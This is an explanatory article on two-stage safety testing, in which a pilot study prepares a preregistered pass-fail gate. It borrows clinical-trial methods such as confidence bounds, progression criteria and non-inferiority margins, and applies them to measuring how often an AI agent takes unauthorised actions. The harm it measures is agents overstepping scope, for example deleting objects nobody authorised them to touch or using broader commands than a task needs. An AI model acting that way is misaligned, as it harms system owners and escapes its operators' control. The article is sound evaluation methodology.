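# Two-stage gates in safety experiments: how a first study prepares a later pass-fail test

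## What a two-stage gate is

A two-stage gate is an experiment in which a preliminary study prepares a formal pass-fail test. Clinical researchers have long used small trials to find a promising dose and problems with the procedure, then a larger trial to determine whether the treatment works. People who test AI systems for safety face a similar problem. They have to show that a harmful behaviour is rare, but they often start without knowing how rare it is or whether their instruments can detect it.

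Suppose a team wants to release an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. The team must first show that the agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1% of its runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. The team makes 200 exploratory runs, reads the logs and fixes its measuring tools. It then writes down what will count as a pass and makes a new set of runs to determine whether the agent passes.

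The team also needs to define "unauthorised action", and could borrow a definition from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests coding agents on vaguely worded instructions for managing software systems. In that test, an agent hits a wrong target when it stays in its own area but deletes a neighbouring object that nobody authorised it to touch. It oversteps its scope when it reaches into another owner's area or uses a broader command than the task needs. The test also counts runs in which an agent neither finishes the job nor does anything forbidden. A broken agent will produce many of these runs, which can make it look safe.

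### The basic terms

In the *first stage*, researchers describe what the agent does, measure how often it does it, and prepare the later test, but they give no verdict. Medical researchers have a close equivalent. Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, define a feasibility study as a study of whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it, and how. In a pilot study, researchers investigate the same questions by running the future study, or part of it, on a smaller scale. Eldridge and colleagues also note that some researchers use the label "pilot" for what is really a small, opportunistic trial of whether a treatment works. Researchers never use a first stage, as defined here, to answer that question.

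The *gate* is the later test, which the agent passes or fails under written rules. It differs from an ordinary measurement because each result has a stated consequence. The team releases the agent if it passes and withholds it if it fails.

The *criterion* is the full rule for a pass. It specifies the quantity measured, the limit, which runs count, what happens to a run that crashes halfway, and how sure the team must be. "Fewer than 1%" gives only the limit, so no one could apply it on its own. The *margin* is the largest harm that the team would still accept, here a rate of 1% of runs.

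A gate can make two kinds of mistake: a *false pass*, where it passes an agent whose true rate of unauthorised actions exceeds the margin, and a *false fail*, where it fails an agent whose true rate is acceptable. With a fixed number of runs, a stricter rule makes false passes rarer but false fails more common, so the team has to decide which mistake would be worse.

The first stage is also exploratory, meaning that researchers let the data suggest the questions, while the second is confirmatory, meaning that they test a claim they fixed beforehand. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* lists other names for this pair, such as hypothesis-generating and hypothesis-testing, or postdiction and prediction. The tolerance for error usually differs too. According to *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory*, a common view holds that exploratory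 research should miss little, even if it raises false alarms, while confirmatory research should raise few false alarms. So in the first stage the team wants to look at every suspicious log entry, including the many that turn out harmless, and at the gate it guards against declaring something safe when it isn't.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the division does not hold up on statistical grounds alone, partly because reformers use "confirmatory" in several senses, such as for formal tests as opposed to informal ones, or only for tests that researchers registered in advance. The criticism seems fair, but a gate needs only a narrow version of the distinction, which is whether the team fixed its criterion before anyone could have seen the data that decide the verdict. The *freeze* is the dated moment after which the criterion may not change without a recorded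 amendment, and *fresh data* are data that did not exist, or that nobody had seen, at that moment.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how strict a two-stage gate can be. It addresses p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted result. The researchers ran a pilot on 14 existing models, registered their full protocol on March 25, 2026, and then used the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, as their confirmatory case. The model did not exist when they registered the protocol, so they could not have seen its answers beforehand.

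### What 200 clean runs show

Even if the agent takes no unauthorised action in 200 first-stage runs, the best possible result, it may not meet the 1% requirement, so the gate is still needed.

If an agent's true event rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no event in 200 runs is (1 − *p*)^200. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would therefore have a 0.13 probability of completing the first stage without an event.

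To find out which rates the clean result does exclude, raise *p* until a clean result would be a 5% fluke. Setting (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

This is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest rate of harm still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level, here a one-sided 95%. Drug-safety researchers approximate it with the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives as 3/*n* for a study of more than 30 people with no events. For 200 runs, the rule also gives 1.5%.

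The bound is only an upper limit, so the agent's true rate could be 0.1%, or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can make a side effect nobody has observed seem more frequent than it really is. The 200 runs therefore give no reason to think the agent is bad. They are an *inconclusive result* because they neither rule out a rate above 1% nor establish one.

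The criterion should state the confidence level, because the bound depends on it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for any level, and the same 200 clean runs give a bound of 2.3% at 99% confidence and 0.8% at 80%. If the criterion left the level open, a team could choose 80% after seeing the data and claim, with correct arithmetic, that it had shown a rate below 1%.

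All these figures assume that the team would have noticed any event and that the runs are independent. If the team's log scanner catches only half of the unauthorised actions, a bound of 1.5% on detected actions allows a real rate of about 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test authors usually write many variants of a few templates, so results within a family are similar. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9, so 200 runs carry roughly as much information as 105 independent ones. Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, treats this correction as a rough guide, but related runs certainly make the bound worse.

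More clean runs would bring the bound down, and 299 independent ones would suffice for a margin of 1%, by Kaur's calculation.

### Three ways to use the first study's results

A team that says its gate "uses the results of the first study" can mean that the results decided whether to hold the gate at all (permission), shaped the gate (design), or count toward the verdict (evidence). Each use carries a different risk.

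**Permission.** The team announces in advance that it will hold the gate only if the 200 runs contain at most two unauthorised actions. An agent with a true rate of 3% would pass this rule about 6% of the time, so the team would rarely waste a gate on it. The main risk is turning away a good agent by chance. This happens about 8% of the time for an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, but it would happen 63% of the time if the team allowed no unauthorised actions in the first stage. Permission does not make the gate easier to pass, provided that the gate uses fresh data and those data must meet the criterion by themselves.

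Some clinical trials have enforced a gate of this kind, and others have relaxed it. Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, describe COMMANDO, a trial of a computerised weighing scale meant to slow down the eating of obese children. The trial stopped after its pilot missed all its targets, which covered eligible families, use of the device, eating speed and follow-up. A Sheffield trial of exercise "boosters" also missed its targets, but its investigators changed the design and went ahead. It later closed early because it could not recruit and keep enough participants. Avery and colleagues nevertheless prefer a traffic-light rule (stop, amend, go) to a simple stop or go, since many early problems can be fixed. That seems right for recruitment. In a safety experiment, any decision to amend needs close scrutiny, because a team that badly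 wants to proceed will judge most problems fixable.

The first stage informs the design of the gate. In the first stage, the team discovers that its scanner misses deletions the agent makes through a script, so it repairs the scanner before the gate. It may also learn how long a run takes and how many crash, and plan the number of runs accordingly. By-Band-Sleeve, a British trial of obesity surgery, used its pilot in this way. More patients than expected were eligible, but fewer agreed to have their operation assigned at random. The investigators lowered their recruitment forecasts and added a third operation that surgeons had begun to use widely in the meantime.

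The team might fit the gate to the agent's behavior in the first study. Say the 200 runs contain three events, and in each the agent read a configuration file outside its folder. The team might decide that reading is not really an "action" and narrow the definition, or note that three in 200 is 1.5% and move the limit to 2%. The agent then passes on fresh runs, with honest counting, but the test is easier than the one that mattered. Fresh data can't prevent this, but it helps if the team keeps a record of how it developed the gate. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped their final hypotheses. Preregistration, the practice of filing the plan before the data exist, then commits the team to what it wrote.

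It can still be legitimate to rely heavily on earlier results when designing a later stage. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports three preregistered gates, all of which failed. Each failure determined the design of the next stage, but the protocol barred the researchers from lowering a threshold after seeing data and required them to report pilot results alongside the confirmatory ones.

The team can count the first study's runs as **evidence** in the later test. It has 200 clean runs, makes 99 more, finds those clean too, and reports 299 clean runs and a bound just under 1%. This saves 200 runs, and it is sound if the team committed beforehand to count the first 200 whatever they contained and if neither the agent nor the scanner changed in between.

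A false pass becomes more likely when the team can decide, after seeing the first runs, whether to count them. An agent whose true event rate is just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a planned test of 299 runs, all of which must be clean. Suppose the team does 200 runs first. If they are all clean, it keeps them and adds 99 more. If they contain an event, it dismisses them as "only exploratory" and starts again with 299. The agent now has two chances to pass, and the probability of a false pass rises to about 9%, even though nobody has falsified any data. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American text of an international draft guideline, describes a related problem in which investigators change a trial's size after an interim look at the treatment's effect. If the final analysis ignores that change, the probability of a false positive can more than double.

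Medical researchers use different terms depending on whether a study's early data count toward the final result. They exclude an external pilot's outcome data from the final analysis but may include an internal pilot's, though Avery and colleagues caution that a substantial change to the intervention or the outcomes may rule this out. For trials that put both phases under one protocol, Burdon, Jaki and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Clinical Trials*, call a design operationally seamless if it keeps the two phases' data separate and inferentially seamless if the final analysis also uses the early data.

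A single first stage can serve all three purposes. In Horizon III, a trial of the cancer drug cediranib that Burdon and colleagues describe, a monitoring committee found after the first phase that the 20 mg dose met the preset conditions for continuing (permission). The trial went on with that dose and dropped the 30 mg one (design), and data from 225 patients were used in the decisions of both phases (evidence). Anyone who judges such a study has to check each purpose separately, because handling one carefully doesn't ensure that the other two were handled well.

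### Why split an experiment, and what the split costs

Teams most often run a first study to save money. A gate of several hundred runs is expensive if someone has to read every log by hand, so a team wants to find out early if the agent has no chance of passing.

A better reason is that, before the first runs, the team does not know whether its scanner works, whether two reviewers would classify the same log alike, or how many runs will end without a usable result. SUN-D, a Japanese trial of antidepressants, used its pilot to check such things, including the agreement between raters on the main outcome. If a team discovers halfway through a gate that its reviewers disagree, it can only change the scoring mid-test or finish a test it no longer trusts.

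Running a small first study is also safer. If an agent takes an unauthorised action in 5% of runs, a gate of 1,000 runs on live systems would produce about fifty such actions, some of them irreversible. Fifty cautious runs in a sealed copy of the system would have a 92% chance of revealing at least one.

The FDA draft adds that investigators who replace a series of trials with one elaborate adaptive trial lose the chance to think about each trial's results before designing the next.

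The drawback of separate stages is that they take more time and data. *A multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design for binary outcomes* compares two separate trials with a seamless design for tuberculosis drugs. The separate trials would take about 8.5 years, while the seamless design would take at most 5 and need over 100 fewer patients. However, most of the time difference comes from an assumed three-year pause between the separate trials, which reflects funding and paperwork more than statistics. A software team can go from one stage to the next in days. Its larger worry is that the agent may change between stages, so that the first study describes a version the team no longer plans to release.

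Reusing the early data also takes extra work. *Optimizing the data combination rule for seamless phase II/III clinical trials* points out that regulators are likely to want the complete protocol for a combined trial at the outset, and that the gain from the extra data has to justify that effort. In the scenario, the team that keeps its stages apart uses 200 runs for preparation and cannot count any of them towards the verdict. If runs take little time or money, that is a small sacrifice for a verdict that nobody can attribute to selective counting.

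A split can also lose good candidates, because each has to succeed twice. In the tuberculosis comparison, an effective treatment had a 68% chance of passing both separate trials, compared with over 80% in the seamless design.

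## What the first stage should measure

In addition to a count of unauthorised actions, a team that completes 200 runs without reaching a verdict should have a working procedure, consistent grading, a measure that can rise or fall, a rough rate of events, a list of surprises and the cost per run. The order matters because a fault in an early item undermines the later ones. For example, the rate of events means little if two reviewers cannot agree on what an event is.

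### From a working procedure to a price per run

To check the procedure, the team counts the runs that end with a complete, readable log and sorts the rest by cause. If 12 of the 200 runs crash, 94% are usable, and the team would have to launch about 318 runs for a gate that requires 299 usable ones. The team should also know why runs crash before it writes the gate's rule for missing data. An agent may crash a run by deleting part of its own workspace, and a rule that discards crashed runs would then discard the evidence of harm. Sometimes a problem with the procedure is simple to fix. Avery and colleagues report that eight months into the pilot of SUN-D, the Japanese antidepressant trial, the investigators found that some patients had not reached their intended dose on schedule, so they made the dosing timetable more flexible.

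Agreement between graders comes next, and EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a checklist for researchers, includes it among the things to pilot. Suppose two reviewers read all 200 logs. Both flag the same 4, each flags 3 that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 190. They agree on 97% of logs, which sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 3.5% of logs at random would agree on 93.2%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

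κ = (0.970 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.56.

The two reviewers flagged ten logs between them and agreed on four. A team with this result should redraft its definition of an unauthorised action, and decide how many people will read each log at the gate and who will settle disputes. It should also have the same reviewer, or the same automated grader, score some logs twice. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 30 to 50 participants as the usual size for testing a questionnaire's reliability. Thirty logs drawn at random would contain about one event here, so the team should choose a set with many suspicious cases.

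A measure is at the floor when nearly every run gets the lowest score, and at the ceiling when nearly every run gets the highest. Either way, it cannot distinguish a better agent from a worse one. The team should compute the share of runs at each extreme for each task, and rewrite tasks that no agent could finish without overstepping or that give the agent no chance to overstep. It should judge each task by what a well-behaved agent could do, because removing tasks on which the tested agent did badly would make the gate easier to pass.

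If a safety test records zero harmful events, the agent may be behaving well or the scanner may be missing harmful actions. To tell these apart, the team needs a *positive control*, a case known to be harmful, such as a log into which it has planted an unauthorised action. If the scanner finds 27 of 30 planted actions, its observed detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 76% at one-sided 95% confidence. The team can then decide whether to repair the scanner or allow for its misses in the gate's criterion.

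The base rate is worth computing only after these checks. Three events in 200 runs give a rate of 1.5%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.3% to 4.3%. This rules out a rate of 10% and allows a rough estimate of how many events the gate will produce, but it doesn't show whether the agent's rate is above or below a 1% margin. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its rate, so the first stage should also measure how similar the outcomes are across runs of the same task. That similarity determines how many tasks the gate needs and how many runs of each.

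For an outcome measured on a scale, such as the severity of damage, the team also needs to estimate the standard deviation. Many pilot studies cite a rule of thumb of 12 participants per group, which is based on how precisely a study can estimate variance, not its ability to detect an effect. Even the variance estimate is imprecise at that size. With two groups of 12 and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.77 to 1.42 times the estimate, so the required sample could be 40% smaller than planned or twice as large.

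The list of unforeseen outcomes may be the first stage's most useful output, because at the gate the team can count only behaviours that its definitions cover. The team should record each new kind of behaviour and the number of runs in which it appeared. A kind that occurs in 1% of runs has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs, but one that occurs in 0.1% has only an 18% chance. The team can estimate the chance that the next run will show something new by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If the estimate is still high, the definitions are not ready. Four kinds seen once each in 200 runs would give an estimate of about 2%.

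The first stage should measure how much money, computing time and human attention each run takes. If one person needs 20 minutes to read a log, two reviewers who each read the logs of all 318 runs will spend a total of 212 hours. The team may respond by automating part of the reading or starting with the riskiest tasks, but it should not accept a larger margin, because the tolerable amount of harm does not depend on the resources needed to measure it.

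### Why a small study misjudges the effect

A small pilot is a poor source for the *effect size*, meaning how much difference the treatment or safeguard makes. Many researchers also want this number from a pilot so they can calculate *power*, the probability that the main study will detect the effect if it is real.

*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) describes a pilot with 200 people, half of them treated, that estimated an effect of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04. The data are consistent with effects from −0.04 to 0.12. If the researchers assume the true effect is 0.04 and want 80% power, they need about 1,570 people by the standard formula. But the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if the true effect is 0.01, they need 16 times as many, about 25,000. A study of 1,570 would detect that effect only about 11% of the time.

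The error gets worse if the team continues only after a promising pilot. Let the true effect be 0.01 and the standard error 0.04, as before, and suppose that the team goes on only if the estimate reaches 0.04. That cut-off lies 0.75 standard errors above the truth, and about 23% of pilots will clear it by luck. The average estimate among those pilots is

0.01 + 0.04 × φ(0.75) / (1 − Φ(0.75)) = 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.301 / 0.227 ≈ 0.063,

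where φ is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. The pilots that lead to a main study overstate the effect sixfold, though nobody has hidden a result or made a mistake.

Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. In the version they study, researchers calculate the sample size that the pilot's estimate implies and go ahead only if they have the money and time for it. Small estimates imply large samples, so the studies that go ahead are those whose pilots happened to overestimate the effect. Their simulations show that main studies planned this way have less power than intended, even when every pilot is published.

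The textbook chapter *Sample Size Justification* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical pilot of three groups of 25 people, in which group membership truly explains 5.9% of the variation in the outcome. A main study needs about 159 people to detect an effect of that size with 80% power. By chance, the pilot may well show only 1%, and a team relying on that estimate would calculate that it needs 957 people. Many teams would then give up on an effect they had the resources to study.

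Psychiatric and statistical researchers have warned about this for decades. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) lists several works, the earliest from 1978 and including Kraemer and colleagues (2006), that identify a problem with using preliminary data to estimate an effect and then decide what to do next. In a 2011 paper quoted in the textbook chapter, Kraemer and co-authors denied that a pilot gives a meaningful effect size for planning later studies, because small samples are too imprecise. The arithmetic above supports that view for pilots of the usual size. A very large pilot would avoid the problem, but it would cost nearly as much as the main study.

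In a safety experiment, the same selection makes harm look rarer than it is. An agent with a true event rate of 1.5% has a 42% chance of passing the earlier permission rule of at most two events in 200 runs. When it passes, the first stage records 1.4 events on average, a rate of 0.7%. The team then reaches the gate believing that the agent is well within the 1% margin. Fresh data will usually correct this belief, but people who expected a pass may be quick to blame the test.

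It is better to plan the gate from the margin, or from the smallest effect that would matter, and to use the pilot only to check that the plan is practical. *Sample Size Justification* also describes a fallback called safeguard power, in which researchers plan for the lower end of a 60% interval around the pilot's estimate. In the example with 200 people, they would plan for an effect of about 0.006 and need more than 60,000 people, well over twice the number the true effect requires. According to the chapter, such corrections make a plan more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

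### Stop, amend and go

Clinical researchers usually decide whether to continue based on how the pilot ran, and leave the treatment's effect for the main trial. They write *progression criteria*, which are limits on measures such as recruitment and follow-up that determine whether the next stage happens. These are separate from the criterion for passing the gate itself. The pilot-trial extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline, includes progression criteria among the items to report, and Britain's National Institute for Health Research expects applicants to specify them.

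CHEETAH, a trial of whether surgeons prevent infections by changing gloves and instruments before closing a wound, had a typical set of thresholds. *Study protocol for a cluster randomised trial* (Smith and Bhangu, 2022) set the green band at 80% or more for both adherence and follow-up. A result between 50% and 79% on either measure would trigger a review of possible changes. If either fell below 50%, the investigators would discuss with the trial's steering committee whether to continue.

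Avery and colleagues offer advice on how to choose the limits:

- Set recruitment targets as a rate per centre per month. A total to reach by a fixed date mostly measures how quickly the centres opened.
- Choose pilot sites that resemble the later ones. Investigators like to start with their own enthusiastic hospitals, and then overestimate recruitment elsewhere.
- When recruitment falls behind, use the screening records to find out whether staff approached too few people, too few qualified or too few agreed.
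- Make the limits firm enough to push the team but leave room to fix early problems.

For a team testing an agent, the second point means that first-stage tasks should come from the same range as the gate's tasks, including the dull and badly specified ones. The last point is harder to apply to agent tests. Avery and colleagues doubt that anyone would stop a trial by a preset rule without first looking for a remedy, and they suggest that a further pilot period may be needed to show that a remedy worked. A safety team should require that further period, since otherwise "amend" means going ahead without evidence that the remedy worked.

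### The HIP HELPER trial

*Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* (Smith, Khoury and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot with mixed results against the bands. The programme taught relatives and friends how to help someone recovering from a broken hip, through three one-hour sessions in hospital and three follow-up phone calls. Five English hospitals enrolled 51 of a planned 60 pairs of patient and caregiver between April 2021 and February 2022.

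| What the investigators measured | Go | Amend | Stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened patients who were eligible | over 40% | 30–40% | under 30% | 39% (515 of 1,311): amend |
| Eligible patients who consented to randomisation | over 40% | 20–40% | under 20% | 11% (56 of 515): stop |
| Pairs who received the programme as planned | over 70% | 50–70% | under 50% | 48% (12 of 25): stop |
| Caregivers who used it after discharge | over 90% | 60–90% | under 60% | not assessable |
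| Participants who got the other group's treatment | under 5% | 5–10% | over 10% | 0%: go |

Smith and colleagues concluded that a full trial would be viable after changes to the design, even though two results fell in the stop band. Their rules allowed this because they had described the bands as a guide. Their case for amending rests largely on interviews. Patients often refused because they did not want to burden their families, and staff had more success when they approached the caregiver first. The original plan was to approach both together during visiting hours, which Covid restrictions prevented. The explanation is plausible, but consent would have to nearly double to reach even the amend band, and nobody has yet shown that the new approach would achieve that.

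The pandemic explains less of the 48% completion rate. Only two pairs were listed as missing the programme because of staff shortages or interruptions that the investigators tied directly to Covid. The other listed reasons were deaths, patients stopping treatment, transfers and unanswered telephone calls. If those two pairs had completed the programme, the rate would have been 56%, and the verdict would still have been "amend".

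One criterion had no result because only two caregivers returned their logs, and the bands contained no instruction for that case. Smith and colleagues call this a major limitation. A team that does not decide beforehand how to treat a criterion it cannot measure will be free to ignore it. In a safety experiment, an unmeasurable criterion should count as a reason not to proceed.

### Sampling error and the reply of Lewis and colleagues

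One objection to such cut-offs is that they don't account for the uncertainty in an estimate. The 39% eligibility figure has a 95% interval from 37% to 42%, which includes the 40% limit for going ahead. The 48% figure has an interval from about 28% to 69% and comes from 25 pairs, so one more success would have moved it from stop to amend. Even finding no crossover among the 25 pairs in a group is weak evidence, because the upper confidence bound is 11%, which is in the stop band.

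Other pilots have the same weakness. *Recruitment for a digitally based follow-up program* (Kvidaland, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) recorded a "go" because 10 of 16 Norwegian medical practices agreed to join a trial for people with chronic lung disease, which was above the 50% limit. But the interval around 10 in 16 extends from 35% to 85%. The study also set bands for the median number of patients per practice, where 4 to 7 meant amend and 8 or more meant go. The median of ten practices can be 7.5, which fits neither band. CHEETAH's protocol does state an expected interval, 77% to 83% for about 600 patients, but the calculation treats patients as independent. They come from only 12 hospitals, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

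In *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*, Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021) answer the objection by using a hypothesis test to choose the pilot's size. Their null hypothesis is that the true rate is no better than the stop limit, and they recruit enough people to have a good chance of rejecting it if the true rate equals the go limit. With limits of 50% and 75%, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, they need 34 people in the treated group. Up to 17 successes mean stop, 18 to 25 mean amend, and 26 or more mean go. They also allow the amend band to be split, with major changes for results that are not statistically significant and minor changes for those that are.

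HIP HELPER's limits for delivery were closer together, at 50% and 70%. The tables of Lewis and colleagues give 53 to 55 pairs in the treated group for those limits, but the trial had 25. With that number, a programme that truly reached 70% of pairs would have had only about an even chance of passing the test.

The method makes pilots large enough to be informative, but the colour still depends on the point estimate. If the true figure is exactly at the stop limit or the go limit, the estimate lands in the corresponding band only half the time. Lewis and colleagues recommend that the worst result decide the overall colour, so a trial exactly at the go limit on three independent criteria would get an overall green about one time in eight. A team that uses this rule should set its go limits somewhat below the performance it expects, or it will often amend things that already work.

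### Description and verdict in the first-stage report

Lewis and colleagues test only how the study ran, and they cite reviews showing that researchers often use small pilots to test the treatment itself. One review found that 81% of 54 pilot and feasibility studies from 2007 and 2008 had tested clinical outcomes. In another, on physical therapy, 26 of 31 pilot trials used hypothesis tests, and only 4 had a valid sample size calculation for those tests.

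A first-stage report can avoid this by stating counts, intervals and recommendations about the next study. The following pairs use the agent example.

| Wording that describes | Wording that gives a verdict |
|---|---|
| "We found no unauthorised action in 200 runs; the upper confidence bound is 1.5%." | "The agent meets the 1% requirement." |
| "We saw three events without the safeguard and one with it, in 200 runs each." | "The safeguard cut unauthorised actions by two thirds." |
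| "The scanner found 27 of 30 planted actions." | "The scanner would have caught any real problem." |
| "We recommend holding the gate after we redraft the definition." | "The results support release." |

"No significant difference" can be especially misleading. A small study is likely to produce that result even when a harm is real, and a hurried reader will take it as reassurance. "Promising" and "no safety concerns" have much the same effect, because they give an opinion on the question that the later pass-fail test is meant to answer. Smith and colleagues mostly avoid such claims. They ran no formal tests, urged caution about differences between the groups and said that they could not confidently look for a sign of benefit. They also report that no participant had an adverse event related to the study. That is a proper description, but it would be better with an upper bound, since zero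 events among 51 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 5.7%.

The report should also list every pilot, including those the team abandoned. Handley-Miner and Neff (2025), in *A call for greater transparency in piloting*, observe that researchers commonly run pilots but do not report them systematically. If a team ran four pilots and describes only the last, readers cannot tell whether its 200 clean runs were typical or just the ones that finally came out well.

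## What the gate should test

After a good first stage, the team knows how its agent tends to misbehave and whether its instruments work. The team must then turn a worry, such as "the agent might damage things it shouldn't touch", into a claim that data from the gate can support or refute.

### From a worry to a claim

A testable claim might read: "Version 2.3 of the agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1% of the runs it starts, on tasks drawn at random from last month's customer requests. We will release it only if the gate shows this." Each part fixes in advance a choice that someone could otherwise make to suit the result.

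| Question | The team's answer | Risk if the team leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Version 2.3, with the tools and permissions customers will get | The team tests one version and releases another |
| Under which conditions? | A random draw from last month's requests | Easy tasks produce a low rate |
| Which harmful outcome? | Any unauthorised action, under the written definition | Reviewers reclassify awkward cases |
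| Counted per what? | Per run started | A larger denominator shrinks the rate |
| Compared with what? | A fixed limit of 1% | The team picks a flattering comparison |
| Which decision follows? | Release or withhold | A bad result leads only to discussion |

The denominator matters because the same count can give very different rates. If an agent takes about 40 actions per run, three unauthorised actions in 200 runs can be 1.5% of runs or about 0.04% of actions. It also matters whether the limit is binding, since an indicative limit, like some AI developers' thresholds, does not commit anyone to a decision.

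Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to provoke the harm, how they score it, which threats they consider and how they sample. A claim that doesn't specify these has no definite rate to test.

Drug regulators have a similar checklist, which they call an estimand. In the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), it covers the patients, the treatment, the outcome, the summary measure and events that interrupt the planned treatment. If a patient starts a second drug halfway through, for example, investigators must decide whether they want to know the treatment's effect with or without the second drug. The equivalent event for an agent is a human operator stopping a run just before the agent deletes something. If customers will use the agent unsupervised, the team cannot count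 that run as harmless.

### The burden of proof

The rule would be the wrong way round if it passed the agent unless its rate was significantly above 1%, because a bad agent would then be more likely to pass if the team tested it less. Suppose the team uses a one-sided 5% test. With 20 runs, the agent would fail only if it had two or more events, so an agent with a true rate of 5%, five times the limit, would pass 74% of the time. With 200 runs, it would fail if it had six or more events, and the same agent would pass only 6% of the time.

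*Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs”* criticises a veterinary study for this kind of reasoning. The investigators expected a short course of a steroid to work about as well as a long one, and took the lack of a significant difference as support. The letter calls this a perverse incentive, because anyone who wants to show that two treatments are alike should then collect as little data as possible. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that researchers still make this mistake despite decades of warnings, perhaps because they often need to show that an effect is negligible.

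A safety gate should start from the assumption that the harm is unacceptable and require the data to rule that out. Under this rule, an agent could never pass at a 1% limit with only 20 runs, since even 20 clean runs leave an upper confidence bound of 14% on the rate of harm. According to *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, which discusses genetically modified crops, the main advantage of reversing the test this way is that those who want to show a crop is safe have to run a large enough experiment.

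Pesticide regulators apply the same principle in stages. Under *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, a product goes to field studies when simpler tests have not ruled out a risk, so the analysis of the field study assumes that the product harms bees. When the first stage of an AI experiment is inconclusive, the analysis of the second stage likewise starts by assuming harm.

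The reversed rule will delay some harmless systems, and a small team may find the required number of runs expensive. But the delay and expense fall on the people who choose the size of the study and who gain from a pass.

### The non-inferiority test

The standard tool for this is the *non-inferiority test*, which checks that something new is not worse than a comparator by more than a set margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes it for the benefit of a drug and expressly leaves safety out. EMA's draft also covers "non-inferior safety", and the logic carries over once the signs are reversed. Let *T* be the harm rate of the new agent, *C* the rate of its predecessor and *M* the margin:

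- Null hypothesis: *T* − *C* ≥ *M* (the increase in harm is unacceptable).
- Alternative: *T* − *C* < *M* (the increase is acceptable).

The new agent passes if the upper confidence bound on *T* − *C* lies below *M*. If the test uses a fixed limit instead of a comparator, the team sets *C* to zero and *M* to the limit. Both agencies normally use a two-sided 95% interval. Its upper end is a one-sided 97.5% bound, which is slightly stricter than the 95% bound in these examples.

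Suppose the predecessor takes unauthorised actions in 20 of 2,000 runs and the new agent in 24 of 2,000. The increase is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 points, so the upper bound is

0.2 + 1.645 × 0.33 ≈ 0.74 percentage points.

The agent passes if the margin is 1 point but not if it is 0.5, although the difference is nowhere near significant in either case.

An agent can pass and still be less safe than its comparator. FDA's examples of possible results include a drug that is demonstrably worse than its comparator but still within the margin. If a developer compares every release with the one before and allows 0.5 points of extra harm each time, the fifth release could be 2.5 points worse than the original even though every release passed. The developer can prevent this by keeping the same comparator throughout or by adding a fixed limit. The choice of comparator also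 matters, because a poor predecessor is easy to match. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers claims that a system is "at least as safe as" another, requires developers to justify that choice.

### Choosing the margin

For a comparison of risks, EMA wants a margin based on clinical grounds, such as an acceptable increase in risk. A team can likewise set a margin for its agent by starting from how much damage is acceptable. Suppose customers will make 100,000 runs a month, about one unauthorised action in 50 does irreversible damage, and the team and its customers agree to accept at most 20 such cases a month. If each run includes at most one unauthorised action, that limit allows 1,000 unauthorised actions in 100,000 runs, a margin of 1%. If usage grows to a million runs a month and the limit stays at 20 cases, the margin falls to 0.1%.

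The first stage may help with part of this calculation by showing what fraction of unauthorised actions are irreversible, but it can't show that 20 cases a month are bearable. The people who would suffer the damage should judge that, as well as those who would profit from the release. EMA likewise recommends consulting experts or patient representatives.

EMA also warns against several ways of arriving at a comfortable margin:

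- Investigators may not choose an arbitrary margin because a feasible trial could meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out a relevant difference, they should say so.
- They may not widen the margin at the planning stage because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. A faster agent does not earn a larger allowance for deletions.
- EMA strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the trial, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data had no influence.

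The first of these will often apply to rare and catastrophic harms. Kaur compares a model with some harm rate to one with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful response would not shift the odds between the two models by a factor of two. For such cases, Kaur advises requiring other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

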